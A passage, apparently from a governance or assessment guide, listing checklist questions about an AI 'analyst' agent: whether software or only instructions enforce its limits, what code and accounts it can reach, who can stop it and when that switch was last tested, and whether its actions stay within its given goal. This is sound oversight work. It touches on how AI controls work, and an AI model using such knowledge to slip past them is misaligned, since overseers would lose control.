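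- Whether the analyst has to meet every part of the call's definition or only one. If it has to meet every part, a single safeguard may exempt it.
- Whether it can write and run its own code, directly or by operating a computer, and what that code can reach. It also matters whether software outside the model enforces the limits or the analyst has only been told to respect them.
- Which decisions a person makes while it is running, and whether that person knows enough to refuse.
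- Who has the right and the means to stop it, how quickly they would notice a problem, and when somebody last tested the switch.
- Who gave the analyst its goal, and in what words. Its record of past actions may show whether it has done anything that those words don't cover.
- Which websites, accounts and machines it can use, including any that a customer can add later.
- Which model it runs on, how wide a range of tasks that model can handle and how well. The date of the last update matters too, because a verdict about the old model may not apply to the new one.
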